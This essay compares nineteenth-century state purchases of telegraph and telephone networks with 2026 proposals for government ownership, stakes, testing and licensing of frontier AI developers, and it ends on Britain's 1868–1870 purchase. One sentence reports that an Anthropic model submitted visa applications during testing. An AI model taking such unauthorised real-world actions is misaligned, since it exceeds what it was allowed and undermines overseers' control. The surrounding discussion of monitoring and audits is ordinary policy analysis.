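# What state takeovers of telegraph and telephone networks suggest about nationalizing frontier AI

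## What it means for a state to take over a network

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to state ownership, usually by law and with payment to the owners. Few industries were nationalized in as many countries as the telegraph and the telephone. Britain's Post Office bought the country's telegraph companies in 1870 and its last large private telephone company in 1912. Across most of Europe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*, a single state body came to run the post, the telegraph and the telephone, an arrangement known as PTT.

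Private companies ran the telegraph and telephone networks in the United States, except for twelve months in 1918 and 1919 when the Post Office ran them. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), a legal history of the Post Office's control, describes the United States as the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system in 1913. Private companies still competed vigorously in some smaller countries, though, especially in Scandinavia, as the economist Scott Wallsten notes in *Ringing in the 20th Century* (2001).

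### How the wires worked and what they cost

A telegraph line was a long electric circuit with a switch, called a key. When the sending operator pressed the key, current flowed and an electromagnet at the far end moved a lever that clicked or marked a strip of paper. Short and long pulses spelled out letters. A clerk at the receiving office wrote the message down, and a messenger carried it to the recipient's door. Where no direct wire joined two towns, an operator between them took the message down and keyed it again.

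The telephone carries speech, so two speakers need an unbroken path between them for as long as they talk. Running a wire between every pair of houses was impractical, so each subscriber had one line to a central exchange, where it ended in a socket on a switchboard. A signal alerted the operator to a call, the caller asked for a name or number, and the operator joined the two sockets with a cord. Calls to another exchange went over a shared wire called a trunk line.

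Telegraph and telephone lines had to cross land that belonged to someone else. Poles followed roads and railways, and city wires ran over roofs or under streets, so a company needed rights of way, often from a public authority, before it could serve any customers. It also needed new capital continually. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, the largest American telephone company, told Congress in 1919, "You have got to keep on building all the time every day." He said each new telephone took about $150 of investment. AT&T had installed 168,000 of them in the first three months of that year, which comes to some $25 million.

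Companies also needed each other. A company whose wires stopped at the edge of town could sell only local service unless a neighbouring company agreed to carry its traffic further, and the neighbour could refuse or set a price.

### Natural monopoly and the network effect

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. The usual explanation is fixed costs. A row of poles costs much the same whether the street has ten customers or fifty, so the cost per customer falls as customers join, and the largest company can undercut its rivals until they fail. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) similarly argues that a second set of wires and switches made little sense, and that the single network took on duties such as open access in exchange for its position.

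The early telephone fits this account less well than its reputation suggests. Kingsbury explained that an operator's arm could reach about 10,000 lines. A city that outgrew one switchboard needed a second exchange and expensive trunk lines between the two. If every exchange has a direct route to every other, five exchanges need ten routes and ten exchanges need 45. Federal figures for 1916 also show that companies with more telephones spent more per telephone to run them. AT&T began to install automatic switches only in the 1920s, and these removed the limit of the operator's reach but not the cost of the trunk lines.

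Janson and Yoo conclude that economies of scale cannot account for AT&T's dominance. That seems right about the national company, but the figures do not quite rule out a natural monopoly within a city. A city subscriber paid for access to far more people than a village subscriber did, and a rising cost per line does not prove that two companies could have wired the same city for less than one company could.

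The network effect is a separate idea. It is the gain to each user when others join. With *n* subscribers on one exchange, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs can talk, so 100 subscribers make 4,950 possible pairs. If they are split between two unconnected exchanges of 50, each exchange has only 1,225 pairs, and the 2,500 pairs with one subscriber on each exchange can no longer talk. If the exchanges instead have 60 and 40 subscribers, a newcomer picks the larger one to reach more people, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer.

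A trunk line between the two exchanges restores all 4,950 pairs, whoever owns the exchanges. The network effect is therefore an argument for connection, and it supports a single owner only where companies refuse to connect or charge too much for it. Governments also had the milder option of ordering companies to connect, as Wisconsin did. In 1919 the state had about a thousand independent telephone operators, and the chairman of its regulatory commission told Congress that their costs were low and that he saw no benefit in further federal control.

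Counting pairs of subscribers also exaggerates the network effect, because most people want to talk to only a few others. AT&T reported in 1900 that 98 percent of calls from cities went to places within 50 miles. Rival networks could coexist in one town when different neighbourhoods or social classes joined different networks. Drugstores and saloons kept telephones for customers who needed to reach someone on the other network. In 1907 the independent companies together had more subscribers than AT&T.

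### Forms of state control

A government that dislikes how a network is run has several options short of buying it. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the state does | Who owns the network | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (concession) | Permits a company to operate for a fixed time on set terms, sometimes with a right to buy the business at the end | The company | The company | British telephone companies after 1880 |
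| Rate regulation | Sets or approves prices, usually through a commission | The company | The company | American telephone companies before 1918 |
| Equity stake | Holds part of the shares, with or without votes or a veto | Shareholders, including the state | The company | The US government's stake in Intel |
| Temporary possession | Takes control for a limited time, usually a war, and pays for the use of the property | The company | Managers who answer to the state | American telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919 |
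| Full ownership | Holds the whole business, though others may compete | The state | Usually the state | The Washington–Baltimore telegraph line, 1845–1847 |
| Ownership with a legal monopoly | Holds the whole business and forbids competition without its permission | The state | The state | The British telegraph after 1870 |

The order follows legal form, which does not always match the state's real power. A company that expects the state to take its wires when its licence ends has little reason to improve them in the last years, so a licence can be less mild than it looks. Wallsten found fewer telephones and higher prices where licences let the state take a firm's assets. The American government once had a similar power over the telegraph. In 1866 Congress gave it the option to buy every line at a price set by arbitrators, but the government never used it.

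The effects of rate regulation are also uncertain. In *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, Gabel recalls a motto on the wall of Michigan's utility commission that called regulation the law's substitute for competition. He adds that few who repeated it had checked how the two compared on price, growth or innovation.

A state can block a company's decisions while owning only a small share of it. The U.S. government used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. A legal monopoly gives a state more control, and it can extend to inventions that the law's drafters never considered. In 1880 a British court ruled that a telephone was a "telegraph" under an Act of 1869. From then on, private telephone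 companies needed a licence from the Post Office, which later competed with them.

One party can own a network, another can operate it from day to day, and a third can have the final say on prices, investment and use. The US Post Office owned the first American telegraph line and leased it to a private operator in 1847. In the 1918 takeover, shareholders kept their property, but the Postmaster General could set the rates. Janson and Yoo call that takeover "more akin to a change in management" than a change in ownership, though even this may overstate how much changed inside the company, where employees still reported to the same managers.

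### Why governments acted, and how to judge the results

Officials repeatedly gave four reasons for takeovers: cost and price, fear of private monopoly, security, and wartime need. In 1871, President Ulysses Grant argued for a postal telegraph mainly on grounds of cost. He expected it to charge less than the private companies and to reach parts of the country where they would not build. His hope for wider reach was an early form of universal service, which aims to serve everyone at an affordable price, including in places where service loses money.

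Fear of private monopoly is even older. In 1844, the year Samuel Morse sent his first message from Washington to Baltimore, the politician Henry Clay warned that private owners of the telegraph could "monopolize intelligence", meaning news, and profit from it in commerce.

Security and wartime need are easy to confuse, and Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General who took over the American wires, combined them in a letter to Congress in June 1918. His security argument was that government control would keep spies from using the network. His wartime argument was that a large part of the system might be paralysed, which would harm military preparations. The difference affects how long a takeover can last. The need to guard against spies and protect secrets continues after a war, but the need to keep troops and factories in touch through a strike is much weaker after the armistice.

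Each of these motives met with objections. President William Taft told Congress in 1912 that he had seen no evidence that the government could run the telegraph more cheaply or efficiently than private companies, and he disliked the idea of adding so many public servants.

The stated reasons were not always complete. Britain's Post Office also feared losing revenue. Burleson had asked for public ownership of the telegraph and telephone in December 1913, before a war in Europe could justify it, so the reasons he gave in 1918 cannot have been his only ones.

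The three most important results are innovation and growth, security, and public accountability. Innovation and growth cover how many people got a telephone, what they paid, how long they waited, and how soon new equipment arrived. Growth is usually measured by telephone penetration, the number of telephones per 100 or 1,000 people. Security includes keeping foreign agents off a network, but a state that can do this can also listen to its own citizens on it. Public accountability means whether voters, courts or regulators can make the people in charge answer for their rates and conduct.

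A takeover can do well on one of these and badly on another. A government department can cut prices at once and please voters, but it cannot sell shares to investors willing to take a risk. It has to pay for new lines from taxes, revenue or debt, and low prices leave less revenue for them.

### Frontier AI developers

These arguments are now being made about frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training uses compute, the chips and data centres on which models run, and produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if training costs grow to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only very large companies, national governments or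 a project among allies will be able to pay, and that companies are less secure than states. Other advocates, such as Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, base their case on the danger of AI and the power of private companies. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that by June 2026 the idea of a public stake in the companies had attracted both the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump. The same month, Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warning industry colleagues that supporters of nationalization had momentum. Opponents such as the R Street Institute count even a partial stake as "soft" nationalization.

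### Why one case proves little

Governments chose when to take over networks, often when service was already poor or during a war, so what followed reflects those circumstances as well as the takeover. Wallsten found in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (2005) that whether a European government controlled the telephone depended mainly on its earlier involvement in the telegraph. A government involved in the telegraph had revenue to protect from the telephone. If its telephone system then grew slowly, the cause might be state ownership, this conflict of interest, or whatever had led the state into the telegraph.

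The effect of a takeover on rates is the difference between what people paid and what they would have paid without it, which has to be estimated. American telephone rates rose while the Post Office was in charge, and the public blamed the Post Office. But AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. Kingsbury said that under private management the company would have spent the same months seeking rate increases.

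Comparing two countries raises a similar problem. Brazil's state telegraph had 1,300 miles of line in 1869, while the United States, with a similar area and four times the population, already had 80,000 by 1866, or about fifteen times as much per head. Private enterprise may not explain the whole gap. *One System, Universal Service?* (2018), which gives these figures, attributes the slow growth of such state systems to a shortage of capital, which might also have held back a private company in Brazil.

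Even the United States is a poor example of a country free from nationalization, because its private companies always faced the threat of it. AT&T spent four pages of its 1911 annual report arguing against government ownership of the telegraph. Fear of a takeover may explain some of what the private companies did well.

Researchers can remove some of these difficulties by using data from many countries over many years. They can then adjust for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country at once. They have much more trouble separating the effects of a takeover from those of something else that happened in the same country at the same time, as a war often did.

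## Proposals for government control of frontier AI developers

Most of the ways governments once controlled telegraph and telephone companies have counterparts in current proposals for frontier AI. Some writers want the state to own the developers outright. Others propose government shareholdings, a joint national project or a power to stop dangerous models. Nearly all of these proposals concern the United States, where the leading developers are based. The US government has already gained a good deal of influence over new models without buying the companies that make them.

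### Full public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning both companies into federal agencies, but only if investors give up on them. They think investors might well do so, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Competing models perform similarly, which keeps prices low, and other developers, many of them Chinese, give away models that are only a few months behind. Even a company with a very popular product could therefore fail to ever repay its investors.

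The plan would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centres would become a locally or regionally owned utility with regulated rates, like many water and power systems. Staff would get civil-service pay, and executives and investors would not get generous payouts. The public would have models open to inspection and free of advertising, and the country would waste less on rival companies' duplicate training runs.

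Schneier and Sanders's proposal is weakest on staffing. They attribute much of the companies' value to their scientists and engineers, but propose cutting those people's pay and inviting anyone dissatisfied to leave. If a model loses its value within months, a state that acquired the weights but lost the researchers would soon own very little. The condition they set has also not been met, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the largest offering on record.

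Ackerman, by contrast, worries less that the companies will fail than that they will succeed, and he cites their own employees. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman concedes that such forecasts may also serve to inflate the companies' value, and he complains that outsiders cannot tell real warnings from promotion because they cannot see inside the companies. That complaint supports inspection at least as well as ownership, because an inspector with full access could find out without the state buying the companies.

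### Equity stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50 percent of the large AI companies. OpenAI has offered the government a 5 percent stake, which it presents as a way to share AI's gains with the public. R Street, which opposes both ideas, describes President Trump as an ally of the Sanders proposal. It also cites reports that senior officials held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers about buying shares or sharing profits.

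The size of a stake matters less than the rights that come with it. A 5 percent stake without votes brings in money only when the company pays a dividend or the government sells. A 50 percent stake with ordinary votes would let the government block any motion that needs a majority. A "golden share", such as the one the government holds in U.S. Steel, carries a veto over particular decisions. The Trump administration took direct stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within about a year.

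Some people want the government to own a stake in AI companies without wanting it to control them. They would put the shares in a national wealth fund or pay taxpayers a dividend from the companies' revenue, and non-voting shares would be enough for that. Even a non-voting stake would give the government a reason to want the companies to grow quickly. A government that depends on the dividend may be slow to block a profitable model, much as governments that earned revenue from the telegraph had a reason to dislike the telephone.

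### A single project led by the state

A third group of proposals would combine the leading developers' work. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that training will cost more than most companies can afford, and proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership. The partnership would accompany domestic regulation and two international arrangements modelled on those for nuclear technology. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already proposed a more national version in November 2024, a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work).

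Besides the money, supporters expect gains in safety and security. A developer with no domestic rival has less reason to cut its safety testing short, and one well-guarded site is easier to protect from spies than several ordinary companies. Neither gain is certain. The race with other countries would continue, and a project this large might intensify it. A spy who got into the single site could also steal everything at once. The larger objection is that whoever commanded the project would control the most capable AI in the country, and no second developer would be able to notice its mistakes.

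### Control without ownership

R Street uses "soft nationalization" to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing. Others use it to mean government control through contracts, security rules and orders while shareholders keep their property. The second meaning is close to what the US government did from May 2026 on.

That month the leading American companies agreed to submit models for testing before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that a group of agencies tests them for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversees the group. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

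President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second channel. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and the government and developer choose those partners together. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence.

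Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship overnight, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Habtoor Research recounts.

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI accepted a restricted launch, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. On June 26 it opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration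 cleared a general release about twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration finished the testing framework in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

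The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. Two episodes and an unseen document are thin evidence for a system. Still, the government kept a finished model from the public both times, and the second company yielded two weeks after seeing what happened to the first. No public rule requires a developer to ask permission, but it cannot safely assume that it may release its most capable model when it likes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, preferred this to the earlier policy of doing nothing, but he objected to politicians making secret, case-by-case decisions.

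The administration's public programme is milder. On September 29 Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his new term for AI, with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

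The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, follows up. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. In October, the task force told developers to report such incidents. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates it agreed with the six companies in December. By December 31, each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first board review. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date without having learned anything from its auditor.

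### Licensing and inspection by law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two bills and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would replace this mixture with a statute. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up regular testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
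|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Conditions for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the old telegraph licences, but it would license each model instead of the business. Hashim and colleagues note that the Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

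The SAFE AI Act would intervene further in how a company operates. Its evaluators would test models before the developer uses them internally, as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in practice forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay in a field where GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to full release in under two weeks.

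The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though Representative Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Its sponsors have not yet introduced it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

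Congress and the companies have also circulated weaker drafts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In October, *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. Ackerman writes that it would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A threshold for one remedy does not make smaller harms legal, so he is unfair to describe this as permission to kill up to 50 people. But the threshold was high enough to anger people who usually side with Anthropic. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already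 was. Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a stronger line in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, which would allow intervention before a model's release. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

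### The case against state control

R Street, which favours free markets, argues first that nobody knows in advance which AI designs will work, and that competition is the way to find out. A government that owned all or part of the leading developers would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and officials tend to protect what already exists. R Street points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading developers. It adds that private investment built the American lead over other countries, which a government-run industry could lose.

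The second argument is about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually identifies the public interest with the interests of the companies it depends on. He later joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and decided that the only solution was to abolish the board. His example concerns the regulation of private companies. Each of the new bills would create a regulator for a single industry, so the example counts against them at least as much as against public ownership. R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every business.

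Something like regulatory capture may have already begun. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read the unpublished testing framework, and that developers of open models were largely left out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But that does not show that Amodei's reasons are insincere, and the charge would apply to almost any safety rule that established companies support.

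R Street's last argument, and the one that applies least to a steel mill or an airline, concerns speech. People increasingly form their beliefs from the output of AI models, so an official with power over a developer could press it to favour some opinions and suppress others. Sacks warns of a "Central Government AI" with power over information and behaviour. R Street's example is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. The licences gave him enough leverage even though he owned no part of the broadcasters.

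Critics on the left have the same fear. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Unlike R Street, it wants the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and it concedes that another president might have acted against Mythos too. It would require the government to disclose each restriction, let the company challenge it in court and allow Congress to overrule the president.

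#### The precedents each side cites

R Street uses three European cases to argue against equity stakes. The French case shows most clearly how a small holding can turn into control. In 2015 the carmaker Renault proposed a resolution to keep one vote per share, but the state had recently passed a law giving double votes to long-term shareholders, including itself. The government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake from 15 to almost 20 percent, and used those votes to defeat the resolution.

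The other two cases are less clear. R Street blames slow German broadband on the state's remaining stake in Deutsche Telekom, but the company, a former monopoly, also had its own reasons to delay because it had a copper network to protect. Airbus suffered when the A380 airliner ran two years late and France and Germany fought over which country's workers should lose their jobs. But it also became a serious rival to Boeing, as R Street admits, after private European companies had failed to do so.

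Schneier and Sanders cite American public research in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, municipal water and electricity, and national supercomputing centres. They add that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Governments built most of these institutions themselves. These examples show that public bodies can do advanced research, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a state takes over a working private company and has to keep its staff.

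Both sides mention telecommunications, but neither says much about the period when governments bought telegraph and telephone companies. R Street refers to the "managed" telephone monopolies of the twentieth century, which in the United States were private. Deutsche Telekom is a closer parallel because it grew out of Germany's PTT, but R Street's complaint is about the years after 1996, when the state had begun to sell shares in the company.

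### What US law allows

Congress could buy an AI company by passing a law and funding the purchase. It did something similar for several bankrupt railways in the northeast by creating Conrail, which took over their lines in 1976. The government sold Conrail to investors in 1987. Schneier and Sanders have this kind of rescue in mind, and it would be much cheaper than buying a company that investors still value highly.

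If the owners refuse to sell, the government can use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at the market price. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and model weights would probably qualify. The president generally needs a statute to take property this way. The government cannot take a workforce by eminent domain, so it might pay full price for the weights and computers and still lose the researchers.

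The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government a way to control companies without buying them. It lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information, and in 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The government can use the remaining powers to get a company's existing product before other customers do, but it is much less clear whether it can make the company build a different product, such as a model without its usual restrictions.

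Presidents have tried to take over companies without authorization from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take temporary possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it revised labour law in 1947. In a concurring opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

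A president who seized an AI company by decree, even in an emergency, would face the same objection. The measures of 2026 are harder to challenge. The directive against Anthropic used export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the administration could cite an act of Congress. Its request to OpenAI had no such basis but did not need one, because OpenAI agreed, and a court has few grounds to intervene when a company has consented, even reluctantly. The June executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

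### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms by pressure alone. Anthropic supplied models for classified military systems, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop these exceptions. It also threatened to name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the models were essential to national security and the second that they endangered it.

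Anthropic refused to give in, and the Pentagon chose the label. The next day OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress, the legal and political fight was still in the federal courts that summer. The Center suspects that the dispute influenced the June export controls on Mythos and Fable 5. That is possible, but the administration soon asked OpenAI to hold back a similarly capable model, which suggests that officials were also worried about the models themselves.

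The government therefore failed to change Anthropic's terms and got what it needed from a competitor. If it had owned the company, it could have rewritten the terms itself. But the Pentagon's threat was credible only because it could buy elsewhere, and Anthropic could refuse only because it had other customers. A single national project would leave the government with no other supplier and the developer with no other customer.

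## Britain buys its telegraph companies, 1868–1870

Most continental governments built and ran their own telegraphs from the start. In Britain, private investors funded the whole system, and the state bought it from them in 1870 as a working business. The purchase is an early example of what a state pays and what it gets when it takes over a privately built network.

### The private telegraph in the 1860s

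Three companies carried most of the traffic. The Electric and International, founded in 1846, had about 10,000 miles of line, and the British and Irish Magnetic had about 4,700. The Electric also had exclusive agreements to run wires beside most railways, the cheapest route for a line, which shut out later companies. The third, the United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company, borrowed its plan from the penny post. According to BT Archives' *Private telegraph companies*, it meant to carry any message of twenty words for one shilling, whatever the distance. (A shilling was 12 pence, and 20 shillings made a pound.)

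The older companies had been charging up to five shillings. They matched the new rate wherever they competed with the United Kingdom company, and the Electric reported a loss on every shilling message between London and the big northern cities. The United Kingdom company paid no dividend in four years. In 1865 the three companies stopped competing on price and adopted a common tariff of one shilling for up to 100 miles, one and a half shillings for up to 200, and two shillings beyond that.

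The common tariff angered customers. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had campaigned for state purchase since 1856 and now pressed harder. Newspapers complained about the companies' news bureau, which sold them parliamentary reports, foreign news and market prices for £150 to £250 a year. The newspapers' owners thought the price fair but wanted to choose their own news, and the companies would not give up the bureau.

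Service outside the large towns was thin, though it is hard to say how thin. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, graded 486 towns in England and Wales. He rated the service good in 30 percent of them, indifferent in 40 percent and bad in 12 percent, and found none in the other 18 percent. The *New Statesman* (2019) puts the share of the population with poor service or none at about 70 percent. Scudamore's last three groups also add up to 70 percent, but of towns rather than people. He also graded strictly, and could rate a town's service "indifferent" because the telegraph office stood a quarter of a mile from the post office, just outside the town limits.

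Meyer (1907), an American economist hostile to state ownership, points out in his detailed history *The British State Telegraphs* that 25 of the towns on Scudamore's unserved list had gained a railway telegraph office by 1868. More would probably have followed if the companies had kept building. Scudamore himself wrote that the companies were naturally reluctant to extend their lines while the state might buy them. The proposed purchase therefore caused some of the gaps in service that justified it.

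### Scudamore's plan and Jevons's four conditions

In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked Scudamore whether the Post Office could run the telegraph well, and in July 1866 Scudamore recommended buying it. He argued that the companies' prices limited the telegraph to stockbrokers, shipping agents, betting men and others in a hurry. He wanted ordinary people to be able to wire home that they would be late for dinner. He also said the companies wasted money on parallel lines, although he could identify only about 2,000 redundant miles out of 16,000. The Post Office already had a counter and a clerk in thousands of places that the companies did not serve.

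Scudamore's favourite evidence came from abroad. Belgium halved its inland rate at the end of 1865, and traffic rose by 85 percent the next year. But as Meyer shows, an inland telegram in 1866 cost the Belgian state about nine pence and brought in about six. Belgium covered the loss with high charges on foreign messages and on messages crossing its territory between other countries. Scudamore had these accounts when he promised that a British state telegraph would make a profit from its first year.

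The economist William Stanley Jevons made a more careful case in April 1867, in a paper later collected in *Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers* (1883). He thought that no general principle could settle which industries a state should run. The Post Office was efficient and the naval dockyards were a disgrace, so he asked which of the two the telegraph resembled. He concluded that state management works best under four conditions:

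- Many scattered operations need a single system to coordinate them.
- The work is routine.
- The public sees the work and notices failures at once.
- The business needs little capital, so that each year's accounts show whether it is paying its way.

The telegraph met the first three conditions easily. Jevons thought it could also meet the fourth, because he expected the companies to cost only about £2.5 million and improvements to cost the same again, and because private contractors could build and maintain the wires. The railways, with £455 million of capital, failed the test completely.

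His one serious reservation was that telegrams would not bring the same economies of scale as letters. A postman can carry a hundred letters almost as easily as one, but clerks have to receive, key and write out every telegram separately, and a messenger has to deliver it. Between 1856 and 1865 the Post Office's revenue had grown by 46 percent and its costs by only 21 percent, but Jevons saw no reason to expect the same of telegrams. He therefore warned against deep price cuts but, subject to that warning, predicted "very gratifying results" and no loss.

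As an alternative to nationalization, the companies offered to merge, accept maximum prices set by Parliament, and raise dividends above a fixed limit only if they also cut prices. Gas companies later operated under similar rules. The Electric's chairman, Robert Grimston, argued that a merged company could afford unprofitable lines to small places because no rival could undercut it on the busy routes that paid for them. Foreman-Peck, in *Competition, Co-operation and Nationalisation in the Nineteenth Century Telegraph System* (1989), agrees with the companies on one point, finding that their price cartel was inefficient compared with a merger or an agreement to share lines. A regulated merger would have dealt with the duplicate wires, but nobody can say how many villages it would have reached.

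### The Acts of 1868 and 1869

*The Telegraph Act, 1868* empowered the Postmaster General to buy any telegraph business in the country. The three main companies would each receive twenty times their net profit for the year to June 30, 1868 ("twenty years' purchase"). The United Kingdom company had little profit, so it would also receive the market value of its ordinary shares, compensation for future profits, and a payment for its efforts to establish the shilling rate. Other companies could require the Post Office to buy them. Long-serving staff who received no equivalent post would get a lifetime pension of up to two-thirds of their pay.

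The Act also set prices. A twenty-word telegram to anywhere in the United Kingdom would cost at most one shilling, with no charge for the addresses or for delivery within a mile. Newspapers would pay a shilling for 100 words at night or 75 by day, plus twopence for each additional newspaper that received the same text. Grimston had warned in *The Government and the Telegraphs* (1868) that a state telegraph would put messages under official surveillance, and the Act made it a crime for postal staff to disclose or intercept them.

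None of this would take effect unless Parliament also voted the money. William Gladstone's Liberals replaced Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives in December 1868. Their Chancellor, Robert Lowe, complained of an "immense price" and accepted no responsibility for it, but he thought it too late to withdraw. The 1869 Act provided £7 million and added a legal monopoly, which courts later extended to the telephone. Scudamore had told a committee of MPs a year earlier that he would never want such protection, but he now argued that a state obliged to serve unprofitable places needed it. Grimston had made much the same argument for the merged company.

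### Why the price rose

Meyer wrote for American readers and gave his figures in dollars, at about five to the pound. Converted back to pounds, his figures show how far the early estimates fell short.

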